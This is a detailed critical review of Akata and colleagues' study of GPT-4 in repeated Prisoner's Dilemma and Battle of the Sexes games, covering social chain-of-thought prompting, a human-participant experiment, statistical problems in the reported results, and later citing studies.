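# Elif Akata's repeated-games study in Nature Human Behaviour: the human experiments and their reception

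## The two games and the artificial partner

Behavioural game theory is the part of economics that studies how people play strategic games in practice, where they often depart from what a perfectly rational and selfish player would do. Experimenters give two people a small game with fixed rewards, often let them play it many times, and record how they treat each other. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz et al., 2025) applies this method to large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Elif Akata of Helmholtz Munich and five co-authors first had LLMs play one another and then simple scripted partners. How OpenAI's GPT-4 played against the scripted partners led the researchers to test it with people, and 195 participants each played two ten-round games against it.

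Both games are repeated games, in which the same two players play several rounds and see the earlier results. In each round, the players simultaneously choose between two options, and the pair of choices determines how many points each receives. Each player's score is the total from all ten rounds.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's reward and the second is the column player's.

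| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

In any single round, a player scores more by defecting, getting 10 points instead of 8 if the other player cooperates and 5 instead of 0 if the other player defects. But if both players defect in all ten rounds, they finish with 50 points each, whereas they would have 80 each if they had both cooperated throughout.

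A player in a repeated game can punish a defection in the next round, but this threat cannot sustain cooperation when both players know the number of rounds. In a ten-round game, no punishment can follow round 10, so both players defect then. Both can foresee this in round 9, so cooperating in that round brings no later benefit and they defect again. The same reasoning runs back to round 1. Defection in every round is therefore the equilibrium, the outcome from which neither player can gain by departing alone. If the players do not know when the game will end, this reasoning has no last round to start from, and strategies that cooperate only if the other player does can be worthwhile. GPT-4 and the human participants were both told that they had ten rounds.

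### The Battle of the Sexes

The other game is the Battle of the Sexes. A couple wants to spend the evening together, but the wife prefers football and the husband prefers ballet. If they go to different places, neither gets any points.

| | Football | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

In this game, neither option is better regardless of what the other player does. The players earn points only when they choose the same option in a round, but they disagree about which option it should be. Both choosing football is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing ballet. In a third equilibrium, each player picks at random, choosing the option worth 10 to them with probability 10/17. This equilibrium is a poor one because the players match in slightly under half the rounds and each expects about 4.1 points a round.

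People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, alternating between one player's preferred option and the other's. Over ten rounds, this earns each player 85 points, whereas always going to football earns one player 100 and the other 70. Akata and colleagues call turn-taking "not a straightforward equilibrium", which understates how stable it is. As long as one player sticks to the alternation, the other loses 7 or 10 points by breaking it and gains nothing afterwards. Starting the alternation without being able to talk is hard because one player has to accept the 7 points first.

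### How a text model plays a game

The researchers describe the game to GPT-4 in four sentences, one for each combination of choices in the payoff table. Each sentence gives the points that "you" and "the other player" win. The options are called J and F so that loaded words such as "defect" or "football" cannot influence the answer. The researchers also tell the model that it will play ten rounds with the same player, and they end the prompt by asking which option it chooses.

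The model answers with one token, the unit of text an LLM produces at each step. The researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to J and F and take the more likely letter as its move. After each round, a program adds both players' choices and scores to the prompt and submits the longer text for the next round. This written history is GPT-4's only record of earlier rounds. A second model playing as the other player gets the same text with the rewards swapped. The rest of this account uses "base GPT-4" to mean GPT-4 given the rules and the history and asked only for its choice.

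The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero, so a rerun of a game should come out nearly the same. The rates that Akata and colleagues report for individual pairings are all multiples of ten, as they would be if each pairing played one ten-round game. A coordination rate of 50% means five rounds out of ten, and a single different choice would change it by ten points.

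### GPT-4 against scripted partners

Before studying the two games in detail, the researchers ran a tournament across 144 types of two-player, two-option games, with five models playing one another in both player positions. GPT-4 did best overall, earning 85% of the points possible under ideal conditions. It did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma family (87%) than in the family that contains the Battle of the Sexes (80%), so the researchers examined one game from each.

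In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a script that defects in round 1 and cooperates in every round after that. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1, then defected in all nine remaining rounds. It finished with 90 points and the script with 10. If GPT-4 had retaliated once and returned to cooperating in round 3, each side would have scored 74, which is 16 fewer points for GPT-4 but 48 more for the pair combined.

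Akata and colleagues describe this play as "particularly unforgiving and selfish". "Unforgiving" is fair, but "selfish" fits less well, because GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a script that always cooperated, taking 80 points when steady defection would have earned 100. It also cooperated throughout with a second copy of itself. Game theorists call this pattern grim trigger: a player cooperates until the other side defects once, then defects for good. In a game of known length, an equilibrium player would have defected from the start, and certainly in round 10, when no punishment could follow. GPT-4 did not change its behaviour in the last round, and Akata and colleagues suggest that it may lack the ability to reason backwards from the end. Its long run of defections therefore matches the equilibrium, but there is little sign that GPT-4 used equilibrium reasoning to choose them.

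When GPT-4 was told explicitly that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it exploited this by defecting in all ten rounds, which earns the most points against that strategy. Studies have found that people forgive more readily when they know that others sometimes make mistakes, and GPT-4 began cooperating again when the researchers told it this. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, the preprint of the same study, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) report that it resumed cooperating in round 3.

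In the Battle of the Sexes, the scripted partner alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's preferred one, which was worth 10 points to GPT-4. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds, so the two coordinated 50% of the time and GPT-4 scored 50 points. It would have scored 85 if it had alternated with its partner. Unlike the refusal to forgive, this habit lowered GPT-4's own score, which is why the researchers call it a flaw.

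To check that the results did not depend on wording, the researchers reordered the options, replaced J and F with other letters, and gave payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points. They also added cover stories about a cooking competition and a collaborative project. Against the turn-taker, the coordination rate stayed at 50% across the variations in order, labels and units. When the researchers gradually shifted the payoffs from favouring one option to favouring the other, GPT-4 switched to always choosing the option that gave it the higher payoff, but still did not alternate. The Prisoner's Dilemma result was almost as consistent. Both players cooperated in at most a tenth of the rounds in all but two variations, both of which used coins.

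GPT-4 was more flexible with other partners, but how flexible depended on which player it was. As player 1, facing a script that always chose ballet, it gave way often enough to reach 60% coordination. As player 2, facing a script that always chose football, it never gave way and scored nothing. These two situations are the same except that the letters are swapped. GPT-4 failed to take turns in both roles, but how stubbornly it appears to insist on its own preference depends partly on which letter stands for that preference.

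### Predicting the partner and acting on it

To test whether GPT-4 had failed to alternate because it had not noticed its partner alternating, the researchers had it play the turn-taker again and added the question, "Which option do you predict the other player will choose". Its predictions were correct from round 5 onwards. They then showed it the record of the same game, presented as one between two other players, and asked it to predict player 2's choices. This time it was correct from round 3, which is about as early as possible, since it takes two rounds to see both of the partner's moves.

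By the middle of the game, GPT-4 had the information it needed to take turns, but base GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option. One plausible reason is that the model must answer with a single letter, which leaves no room to write down an intermediate step, and nothing in the base prompt asks it to consider the other player's next move. If so, the problem is less an unwillingness to share than a failure to connect two things the model can do separately.

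The remedy that Akata and colleagues tried fits this explanation. Chain-of-thought prompting, already a common technique, has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Their variant, social chain-of-thought (SCoT), makes the intermediate step a prediction about the other player. Each round now has two stages:

1. GPT-4 reads the rules and the history and predicts which option the other player will choose.
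2. GPT-4 then chooses its own option, with that prediction to reason from.

SCoT leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged and does not instruct GPT-4 to be fair or to take turns. The researchers also describe it more loosely, as asking the model to imagine the possible actions and their outcomes before it decides, but it differs from the base version in having the model make a prediction before it chooses.

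Against the scripted turn-taker, GPT-4 with SCoT began to alternate in round 5, the round when its predictions had become reliable. Coordination rose from 50% to 80%, with misses only in rounds 2 and 4. By the payoff table, GPT-4's score rose from 50 points to 71 and its partner's from 35 to 65, so the partner gained more.

That result comes from GPT-4 playing as player 1. When Akata and colleagues had the SCoT version play as player 2 against the same turn-taking script, it coordinated only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for base GPT-4. They report the figure in a heat map but do not discuss it in the main text. SCoT helped considerably in other pairings. Two copies of GPT-4 with SCoT coordinated in every round, compared with 60% for two base copies. As player 2, the SCoT version also matched the football-only script all ten times, which base GPT-4 never did. The researchers judged SCoT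 the most reliable of their modifications and used it, without the hint about mistakes, in the experiment with people. The choice is reasonable given these results, but the 30% figure shows that asking for a prediction does not guarantee turn-taking, even with a partner whose pattern never changes.

### From preprint to journal article

The preprint appeared in May 2023. *Nature Human Behaviour* received the manuscript on 6 December 2023, accepted it on 12 March 2025 and published it on 8 May 2025. GPT-4 was no longer new by then, and other researchers have since tested its successors in similar games.

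The journal article's largest addition to the preprint is the experiment with human participants. The preprint covers only three models, all from OpenAI, and the journal article adds Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The cover stories and the tests with longer games are also new. The preprint already uses the technique of predicting before choosing, but only the journal article calls it "social chain-of-thought". When GPT-4 predicts first, it begins to alternate in round 6 in the preprint and in round 5 in the journal article.

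Both versions of the paper give the size of the tournament as 1,224 games, although the earlier version had three models, which make nine pairings when played in both seats, and the later version had five, which make twenty-five. The number is almost certainly left over from the earlier version.

The journal article also omits a caveat from the preprint, in which Akata and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily exploratory". They say there that they identified the patterns in GPT-4's play after the fact and leave it to later work to test them as hypotheses. The caveat still applies to the games against scripted partners, because the researchers picked two games for a closer look after seeing which ones the models handled well or badly.

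## What happened when people played against GPT-4

The scripts in the earlier games followed fixed patterns whatever GPT-4 did, but people react to their partner. Someone facing a stubborn player may give way, retaliate or stop trying. Akata and colleagues therefore had 195 participants play both games, some against base GPT-4 and the others against GPT-4 with SCoT.

### How the experiment worked

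The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They had to be fluent in English and have at least ten earlier submissions on the site, with an approval rate of at least 95%. Their mean age was 26.7 years (standard deviation 4.2), and 89 were women.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one version of GPT-4 for both games and balanced the order of the games across participants, so that practice or tiredness would not favour either game. Before starting, participants read instructions with screenshots and had to answer every comprehension question correctly. They played ten rounds of each game, with 20 seconds for each choice. They saw the same rules and history that GPT-4 received, in a more visual layout. Between games, the researchers reset GPT-4's prompt so that its play in the second game could not depend on the first.

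The researchers excluded 21 people who missed the 20-second limit. The 195 reported participants probably do not include them, because the tests on scores have 193 degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of participants. If so, the researchers excluded about one in ten of the original 216 players. This could bias the comparison if one version of GPT-4 bored or frustrated more people into missing the limit. The researchers do not report how many of the 21 came from each group.

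The experiment also involved deception. The instructions said that participants would play the two games with different players, and that a partner could be a human or an artificial agent, but each participant played the same version of GPT-4 in both games. After each game, participants guessed whether their partner was human or artificial. At the end, the researchers told them that both partners had been artificial and that the study was about making LLMs more human-like. Psychologists often accept such deception if researchers explain it afterwards. Experimental economists usually avoid it, partly because participants who distrust the instructions may also distrust the stated rewards.

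Each participant received £3 plus a bonus of up to £2 that depended on their score. Akata and colleagues give the bonus rate as "1 cent" a point, although they paid in pounds. They probably mean a penny, since the maximum score was 100 points in each of the two games, and 200 pence is £2. Average pay was £11.41 an hour.

### Scores, coordination and joint cooperation

The results below compare the group that played GPT-4 with SCoT to the group that played base GPT-4. The scores are the participants' own.

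| Game | Outcome | Coefficient (β) | 95% confidence interval | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | Participant's score | 0.74 | 0.32 to 1.15 | 80.6 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Coordination | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.51 | 13.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Participant's score | 0.10 | −0.31 to 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Joint cooperation | 0.24 | 0.05 to 0.42 | 6.5 |

Each coefficient estimates how much SCoT changed the outcome, with positive values meaning a higher outcome. The confidence interval is the range of differences that fit the data reasonably well. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data are if SCoT had an effect than if it had none, so a value of 0.2 means that the data are five times more likely if it had no effect.

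In the Battle of the Sexes, participants clearly did better with the SCoT version, choosing the same option as their partner more often and earning more points. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores did not detectably change.

The rise in joint cooperation is the least secure of the three positive results. The researchers compared the groups on five outcomes, including the guesses about the partner, and do not mention correcting for multiple tests. The simplest correction divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by five, which gives 0.01. The joint cooperation result, with a P value of about 0.011, would narrowly miss that threshold. Both results from the Battle of the Sexes would easily meet it.

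The size of the effects is harder to determine. Akata and colleagues describe their regression estimates as "standardized", which normally means measured in standard deviations, but the confidence intervals for the scores are too wide for that. With 195 people in two equal groups, a difference in standard deviations would have a standard error of about 0.14, while the reported intervals imply 0.21. The coefficients for coordination and joint cooperation are probably changes in log-odds, the usual scale for outcomes that are either true or false in each round, so a coefficient of 0.33 does not mean that coordination rose by 33 percentage points. The article shows the group averages only in charts, and the analysis of play over time is in its supplement.

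The test statistic gives a rough idea of the size of the effect, whatever scale the scores use. For scores in the Battle of the Sexes, t is 3.49, or a gap of about half a standard deviation if the groups were about equal in size. If scores also followed a bell curve, around 69% of the people who played the SCoT version would have scored above the average for the base group. The effect is moderate, and the two groups' scores overlap a lot.

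### What was at stake in the Battle of the Sexes

If base GPT-4 were as stubborn with a participant as it was with the turn-taking script, the participant would earn the most over ten rounds by always giving way, even though GPT-4 would then earn more than the participant.

| How the two play for ten rounds | Participant's points | GPT-4's points | Participant's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist on their own preference | 0 | 0 | £0.00 |
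| Participant takes turns, GPT-4 insists | 35 | 50 | £0.35 |
| Participant always gives way | 70 | 100 | £0.70 |
| Both take turns perfectly | 85 | 85 | £0.85 |
| GPT-4 always gives way | 100 | 70 | £1.00 |

These sums are small next to the £3 that participants received anyway. Perfect turn-taking earned only 15 pence more than giving way every time. A participant who kept taking turns with a stubborn partner, perhaps out of a sense of fairness, earned 35 pence less than by giving way. Participants therefore lost little money by protesting against an unfair partner or by being inattentive. The low stakes cannot explain the difference between the groups, since both had the same incentives, but people might give way sooner if holding out cost them more.

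The table also shows why coordination is an incomplete measure of fair play. Players coordinate in every round when they take turns perfectly, but also when one of them always gives way. So the higher coordination rate with SCoT does not show that people and GPT-4 were taking turns. As player 2, the SCoT version always gave way to the football-only script. If it did the same with a stubborn person, that person would earn 100 points. Higher scores for participants could come from turn-taking, from GPT-4 giving way, or from the two failing to coordinate less often. GPT-4's own scores would help distinguish these explanations, but the article gives only the participants'.

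The SCoT version of GPT-4 coordinated with the turn-taking script far more often as player 1 than as player 2. The article's account of the human experiment omits GPT-4's position. If GPT-4 always had the same position, the benefit of SCoT might be quite different with the positions reversed.

### How cooperation can rise while scores stay flat

How much a participant gains from joint cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what would have happened otherwise. This helps explain the result, which looks odd at first because joint cooperation is supposed to benefit both players. Joint cooperation earns the participant 8 points, which is 3 more than if both players defected, 8 more than if only the participant cooperated, and 2 fewer than if only GPT-4 cooperated.

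Suppose both players defect in all ten rounds of one game, so each earns 50 points. In another game, both cooperate in five rounds, both defect in two, and the participant cooperates while GPT-4 defects in the other three. The participant earns 40 points from joint cooperation, 10 from joint defection and nothing from the other three rounds. The participant's total is still 50, even though joint cooperation rose from none of the rounds to half. GPT-4's score rises from 50 to 80.

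This example is invented, but it illustrates a general feature of these payoffs. The two players together earn 16 points in a round of joint cooperation and 10 points in any other round, so each additional round of joint cooperation adds 6 points to their combined score. Akata and colleagues summarise the result as more cooperation "without changing scores", but this can only be true of the participants' scores. If joint cooperation rose, the combined score rose too, and any part of the gain that did not go to the participants went to GPT-4.

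Participants may also have made a small gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma that the experiment didn't detect. If joint cooperation increased by one round in ten and the players shared the benefit equally, each participant would earn only 3 more points over the game. In the Battle of the Sexes, each additional round of coordination gives the participant at least 7 points, so the same improvement in GPT-4's behaviour would show up much more clearly in the scores. Part of the contrast between the two games therefore follows from the payoffs, which makes it weak evidence that SCoT helps more with coordination than with cooperation.

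### Limits of the design

The experiment's most important omission is a group of people who played against other people. Random assignment allows a comparison of the two versions of GPT-4, but the experiment cannot show whether either was as good a partner as a person. Two strangers with the same time limit and small bonus might have coordinated more or less than people did with the SCoT version. Akata and colleagues do not mention the missing group in their discussion of limitations.

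Karpus, Krüger and colleagues included such a comparison in *Algorithm exploitation*, a set of nine experiments in which people played with either another human or an AI agent. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, but they were less willing to cooperate in return. Without the human partners, the researchers could not have distinguished this from a general reluctance to cooperate. The finding also suggests that beliefs about the partner may have affected play in the GPT-4 experiment. If SCoT made GPT-4 seem more human, participants may have cooperated more partly for that reason, as well as in response to its moves.

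A comparison with human pairs can use existing data. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 126 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against GPT-5.2 and compared them with 108 people who had played one another in an earlier experiment. Cooperation started at a similar level in both groups. Data from an earlier experiment are less reliable than a randomly assigned comparison group, because the participants and the setting may differ, but they give a sense of what is normal between people.

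The number of participants is another weakness. Akata and colleagues did not calculate in advance how many people they needed, and they justify the number as similar to those in earlier publications. That similarity does not show that the sample was large enough to detect the effects they were looking for. With 195 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones. That is enough for the Battle of the Sexes scores, but the study could have missed a small effect on Prisoner's Dilemma scores. The Bayes factor of 0.2 does not rule out such an effect, because the researchers' default method compares no effect with a range of effects that includes many large ones.

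Larger experiments of this kind are feasible. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, recruited 3,552 people online. They also preregistered their experiment, recording their plan beforehand, which makes it easier to tell a planned test from a pattern noticed later. The article on GPT-4 does not mention preregistering the human experiment.

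The 195 participants faced only two artificial partners, both versions of GPT-4. If the researchers kept the temperature at zero, as in the other games, neither version's play would vary much by chance. The statistics are therefore evidence about how other people might respond to these two versions, but not about how people would respond to other models or prompts. The researchers had tested four other models in the earlier games but did not pair any of them with people.

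The experiment also cannot show why SCoT helped. No group played a version of GPT-4 that took a different intermediate step, such as listing the payoffs before choosing. The benefit may come from predicting the other player, as the name "social chain-of-thought" implies, or just from an extra step before the choice. The timing of GPT-4's switch to alternation in the earlier games makes the first explanation plausible, but those games did not include this comparison either.

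Participants also knew that each game would last ten rounds. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that in Prisoner's Dilemma games of known length, people often cooperate for as long as their partner does, up to a certain round, and then defect. With experience over several games, they start defecting earlier. The participants who faced GPT-4 played the Prisoner's Dilemma only once, so they could not gain this experience. An average over all ten rounds also does not show when cooperation broke down. SCoT might have helped the players recover from an early defection or kept them cooperating until nearer the end.

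Akata and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave quite differently when they do not know which round will be the last, and call for more research on such games. In further tests without people, they varied the chance of another round, and GPT-4's behaviour did not change. But people often cooperate more when they are likely to meet again, so an uncertain end could still change the results of games between people and GPT-4.

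The researchers also accept that two games with two options each are a narrow basis for conclusions about social behaviour. They reply that earlier studies often used a single game and had the model play only once, and that repeated games are more like conversation. This is a fair defence of the tournament, which covered 144 games, but a weaker one of the human experiment, which used only two. They suggest testing people on the remaining games, and using trust games and games with more than two players for further study of LLMs. They also suggest asking the models to describe their strategies and comparing the descriptions with their moves.

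## Whether participants took the model for a person

After each game, Akata and colleagues asked the 195 participants whether their partner was human, collecting 390 guesses in all. Participants guessed "human" more often after playing the SCoT version than after playing base GPT-4. The direction may well be right, but one of the printed statistics is wrong and another probably overstates the evidence. The experiment also cannot show whether either version passed for a person as often as a real person would have.

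### What participants had to go on

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges written messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Participants in this experiment saw only their partner's choices between two options over ten rounds. A person could produce any sequence of ten choices, so base GPT-4 would look just like a stubborn human if it chose its preferred option in every round.

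The guesses therefore depend on how participants expected people and machines to play. They may have taken a partner that never gave way for a machine if they thought of computers as rigid, or one that always gave way if they thought of computers as obliging. Karpus and colleagues found that people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, so generosity alone may not have made a partner seem human. A partner that adapted to the other player's moves might have seemed human, and SCoT could help GPT-4 adapt. But Akata and colleagues report only the guesses, not participants' reasons or confidence.

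Response time is another possible cue, since a partner that always answers instantly may seem like a machine. The SCoT version probably took longer to answer, because GPT-4 had to make its prediction before it could choose. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), which reimplements SCoT, uses two separate prompts per player in each round. If participants could see how long their partner took, the SCoT version may have seemed more human partly because it was slower, though the difference may have been too small to notice. Akata and colleagues do not mention in the article whether they disguised GPT-4's response time, for example by making both versions answer after the same delay.

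The second guess may also have depended on the first. By the second game, participants knew the question was coming and could watch for signs of a machine. Because they expected a different partner in each game, those who had judged the first to be artificial might have expected the second to be human. Akata and colleagues give one result for both games combined, so it is unclear whether the difference between the versions came mainly from the Battle of the Sexes, where SCoT had the clearer effect on play.

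### The size of the difference

Akata and colleagues report a coefficient (β) of 0.54 for the difference between the two versions, with a z statistic of 8.31 and a Bayes factor of 17.6. They show the proportions of "human" guesses in a bar chart but do not print the percentages.

If the coefficient is in log-odds, SCoT multiplied the odds of a "human" guess by about 1.7. The proportion of "human" guesses could then have risen from 20% to 30%, for example, or from 50% to 63%. The gap would be less than 14 percentage points whatever the proportion for base GPT-4.

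### Checking the statistics

The printed 95% confidence interval for the coefficient, 0.05 to 0.42, must be wrong because it does not include the estimate of 0.54. The interval for joint cooperation is identical, so someone probably copied it into the wrong place.

The calculations below are mine, based on the figures printed in the article. A z statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment. Dividing the estimate, 0.54, by the z statistic, 8.31, gives a standard error of 0.065, so the interval should run from about 0.41 to 0.67.

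However, 390 guesses are too few for such a precise estimate in log-odds. In a simple comparison of two groups, each group of *n* guesses adds at least 4/*n* to the square of the standard error, with the minimum reached when half the guesses are "human". With 195 guesses in each group, the standard error is at least √(8/195), or about 0.20.

| How the analysis counts each guess | Total number of rows | Smallest possible standard error |
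|---|---|---|
| Once per game | 390 | 0.20 |
| Once per round | 3,900 | 0.064 |

The standard error of 0.065 is almost exactly the smallest possible for 3,900 rows. This may mean that the data had one row for each round, with the participant's guess repeated in all ten rows for a game, and that the analysis treated every row as a separate guess. Repeating a guess ten times adds no information but makes the standard error about three times too small.

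The reported Bayes factor of 17.6 fits this explanation. Akata and colleagues calculated their Bayes factors with a separate t-test. With 195 people, a test statistic of 8.31 would give a Bayes factor well over a billion, whereas 17.6 corresponds to a statistic of about 3. The Bayes factor may therefore come from data that counted each guess only once. It also makes it unlikely that 0.54 is a difference of 54 percentage points, since a gap that large would produce a far larger Bayes factor.

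The results for coordination and joint cooperation may have a related problem. Their standard errors are about 0.092 and 0.094, barely above the minimum of 0.091 for 1,950 independent rounds. These outcomes can change from round to round, so it makes sense to have a row of data for each round. But rounds in the same game are not independent, because two players who have settled into a pattern tend to continue it. Standard errors this small suggest that the analysis made little or no allowance for this. If so, both results are less certain than they appear, which matters most for joint cooperation because that result was already weak. The result for scores in the Battle of the Sexes avoids the problem because its test counted people instead of rounds.

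If the analysis did count each guess ten times, correcting this would leave the estimated difference at about 0.54 but raise its standard error to about 0.21. The z statistic would fall to about 2.6, and the interval would run from about 0.14 to 0.94. That would still be reasonable evidence of a difference, though it would be weaker if participants tended to give the same answer after both games. If everyone did, there would be only 195 independent guesses and z would be about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The direction of the effect may well be the same after correction, but the evidence is probably much weaker than a z of 8.31 implies.

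Akata and colleagues published the participants' data on GitHub, so other researchers could settle the matter by counting each guess once and repeating the test. The wrong interval was already in the article's proof copy, and the published copy in the public archive PubMed Central has the same interval and no correction notice.

### Akata's statement to the press

In *AI Meets Game Theory*, Helmholtz Munich's press release about the study, Akata says that with SCoT the model "started acting in ways that felt much more human". This is a somewhat strong description of the difference between the two versions, but it at least concerns something the experiment measured. Akata's further claim that participants "often couldn't tell they were playing with an AI" is harder to justify.

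Researchers need to see how people judge both humans and machines to find out whether they can tell them apart. Suppose 55% of participants took the SCoT version for a human. If they would also have taken 55% of real people for humans, their guesses would not distinguish between the two. But if they would have recognised 85% of real people as human, their guesses would be quite informative, even though most were wrong about GPT-4. The experiment had no human partners, so it cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

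Comparing the guesses with 50% would not solve the problem, because someone who expected most partners to be human would guess "human" more often regardless of how the partner played. Being wrong "often" is also unremarkable when there are only two answers, since guessing by coin toss would be wrong half the time. In the article, Akata and colleagues make the narrower claim that SCoT led participants to believe "more frequently" that the other player was human. The experiment can test this claim because the claim concerns only the difference between two prompts.

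### A study that included human partners

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) asked participants for the same judgement but paired some of them with real people. The researchers studied how partners develop conventions, shared habits that make it easier to work together, such as taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes. The conventions in this study were short names for tangrams, ambiguous figures made of simple geometric shapes.

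In each round, one partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out from a grid of ten. After each round, they learned whether the choice was correct and swapped roles. Each figure came up five times over 50 rounds, so a pair could settle on a name such as "the ice skater" and reuse it. The researchers compared pairs of people, pairs of AI models (OpenAI's GPT-5), and mixed pairs.

The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. Those paired with GPT-5 first waited for a random length of time, as if the system were looking for another participant. After the last round, participants judged whether their partner was a human or an AI, rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and gave their reasons. Jones and colleagues do not mention disguising how long GPT-5 took to write each message, so response time may have been a cue in their study too.

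Jones and colleagues recruited 168 undergraduates for the first experiment, but 59 did not finish, for instance because they or their partner disconnected, so the results come from the remaining 109. They had planned to exclude people whose messages averaged under 10 characters or whose response times averaged under five seconds, but nobody met either criterion. Losing over a third of the participants could bias the comparison, especially because a human pair has to stop if either person disconnects. The human pairs that finished may have been unusually patient or getting on unusually well.

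For the second experiment, the researchers added a "Humanlike" prompt, in which they told GPT-5 to describe figures by analogy, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They kept the original "Default" prompt for comparison. Of the 142 people who completed this experiment, 39 played with each version of GPT-5 and 64 played in human pairs.

| Partner | Judged human, experiment 1 | Judged human, experiment 2 |
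|---|---|---|
| Another person | 88% | 84% |
| GPT-5, Default prompt | 17% | 12% |
| GPT-5, Humanlike prompt | Not tested | 59% |

Changing the prompt thus had a large effect on whether people took the same model for a human. Jones and colleagues found no sign that participants identified the Humanlike version as an AI more often than they would have by guessing. With only 39 people, this comparison is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 73%. But participants judged real people to be human significantly more often than they did the Humanlike version (P = 0.008).

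The GPT-4 experiment lacks this comparison with real people. Most people who played with the Humanlike version thought it was a person, so one could say they "often couldn't tell" it was an AI. Yet real people passed as human 25 percentage points more often. The SCoT version of GPT-4 could likewise have seemed more human than the base version but much less human than a real person.

Jones and colleagues also found that an AI can pass for human without being as good a partner. In the first experiment, pairs of people chose the right figure 81% of the time in the first ten rounds and 93% in the last ten. Mixed pairs of a person and GPT-5 improved from 54% to only about 70%, although two copies of GPT-5 reached 99%. The model could form conventions with a copy of itself but had trouble forming them with people. The Humanlike prompt improved accuracy and made the messages about as short as those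 between people, but mixed pairs still chose the right figure less often than human pairs. Similarly, a participant's guess that GPT-4 was human is weak evidence that it played as a person would have.

The 84% figure cannot replace a comparison with human partners, which the GPT-4 experiment lacked. Jones and colleagues' participants read or wrote a description in every round, which gave them far more evidence about their partner than Akata and colleagues' participants got from ten choices between two options. With less evidence, Akata and colleagues' participants might have recognised real people much less often, and the SCoT version might have come close to that lower rate.

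## How other researchers have cited and tested the work

### The press release's wider claims

In Helmholtz Munich's press release, co-author Eric Schulz says that GPT-4 sometimes seemed "almost too rational for its own good". He means that it retaliated at once against a selfish move but missed the larger benefits of trust and compromise. That is a fair description of its play in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where refusing to forgive earned GPT-4 more points than forgiving would have, but not in the Battle of the Sexes, where refusing to take turns lowered its own score.

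In the same release, Akata hopes for an AI that could help patients keep taking their medicine, calm anxious people and help them talk through hard decisions. The experiment tested none of these uses. No participant was a patient, and none talked with GPT-4 or took advice from it. Akata presents these uses as the direction of the research, which is a reasonable hope, but the release goes further and describes the findings as groundwork for AI in mental health, chronic disease and elderly care. Getting someone to keep taking a medicine depends on persuasion and on the person's trust, and how often players' choices between two options matched is a poor guide to either.

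### What citing papers use the article for

Four papers from 2026 cite the article for its method or for GPT-4's behaviour, and not for the results from the 195 participants.

Affonso (2026) has applied the method most widely, comparing 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. Affonso's software "follows the three-component prompt structure of Akata et al.", so each prompt contains the rules, the history and a request for a choice. Affonso also labels the options with neutral letters, for the same reason as Akata and colleagues.

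Anwar and Georgalos cite the finding that GPT-4 "tends to be unforgiving after a single defection" as a reason to expect an LLM to behave very differently from a human partner. They also note that GPT-4 did not respond to changes in the probability of another round.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, are more critical. They group the article with nine other studies that "primarily describe realized outcomes of individual experiments" and do not identify the strategy behind those outcomes. The objection has some force, because many different strategies could produce the same ten rounds of play by GPT-4 against one partner. But the script that defects once was designed to probe strategy, and it did separate a player that forgives from one that doesn't. Pal and colleagues also write that studies in this group tend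 to pit LLMs against other LLMs or simple programs, and their summary of the article omits the human experiment.

The human experiment matters most for assessing a remark by Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), whose *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* places the article among analyses that "focus on LLM strategic capabilities in isolation". If "in isolation" means without people, this is wrong about the journal version, whose abstract mentions "actual human players", though it would be closer to the truth about the preprint. If it means without comparing human and machine behaviour on the same task, the criticism holds, because Akata and colleagues did not have people play each other and did not report how people would have fared against the scripts.

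Wang and colleagues took existing data on 411 people who played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs, then had four LLMs play the same programs under closely matched conditions. People and models can therefore be compared directly, but no person in the data played a model. The strongest models won more often than people did. Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which an LLM repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to find short programs that predict each player's choices. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more elaborate record of the opponent's habits than the best program for people. These programs predict choices well but may not match the process that produced them.

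### Playing against GPT-5.2, with and without conversation

Anwar and Georgalos ran the fullest later experiment with people. The version dated 22 October 2026 has 234 participants and includes its own pairs of human players, so the comparison no longer relies only on data from an earlier experiment.

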